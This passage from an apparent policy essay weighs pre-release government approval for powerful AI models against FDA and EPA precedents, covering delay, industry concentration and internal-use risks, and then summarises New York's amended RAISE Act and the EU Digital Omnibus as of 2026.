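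Delay is a more serious objection for AI than for most medical devices. New high-risk devices waited about seven months longer for approval than the devices that followed them. After a delay that long, a model might no longer be the best available, and the delay would keep new tools from people who use them to find diseases or repair insecure software. However, drug trials are slow largely because researchers have to wait for patients to recover or die, whereas many tests of a model take days. A law could also set a deadline for the regulator, though the EPA's old 90-day limit let chemicals through when the agency lacked the time or data to object.

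Critics also expect approval requirements to protect the largest companies. In 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told the US Senate that he favoured licences for the most capable models. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that licensing would concentrate the industry and would be hard to enforce as training got cheaper. Evidence from medical devices supports the concern about concentration, because inexperienced companies submitted many more products once the FDA relaxed its review. Supporters reply that a start-up that can't afford to train a frontier model wouldn't need approval for one, which is true only while the law covers few models. If training costs fall, or if the threshold covers companies that adapt someone else's model, smaller firms will need exemptions or help paying for approval.

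The hardest objection concerns models that a company never sells. A developer can use a model to write its own software or do research long before release, and a thief can steal it during that time. A review just before release would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, for example. The FDA's rules for drug trials offer a partial answer. Before testing a new drug on people, a company must send the agency its plan and wait 30 days, during which the agency can stop the trial. An AI regulator could similarly require permission before a company gives a new model access to its internal systems. The regulator would need staff who understood the model at an early stage, and companies would resist letting officials into their research. California has taken a much milder step by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from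 internal use, normally every three months.

### What governments did in 2026

New York moved away from approval. The RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, but a court could have reviewed their judgement. The amended law dropped the ban and kept the duties to plan, publish and report. It also created an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office can collect information about developers but does not approve their models.

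The EU took a small step toward having a public authority assess AI systems. Under the Digital Omnibus, the Commission will carry out the assessment before sale for some high-risk systems that need an outside check, a job that private notified bodies do for medical devices. These include systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a tool that identifies people from their faces. The Omnibus also calls for enough permanent expert staff at the AI Office, but doesn't give a number.

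This review will cover very few products, because most high-risk systems will still go through internal control and a chatbot with no high-risk use needs no approval. If the AI Office later finds a general-purpose model too dangerous, it can order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, but the weights may already be public by then.
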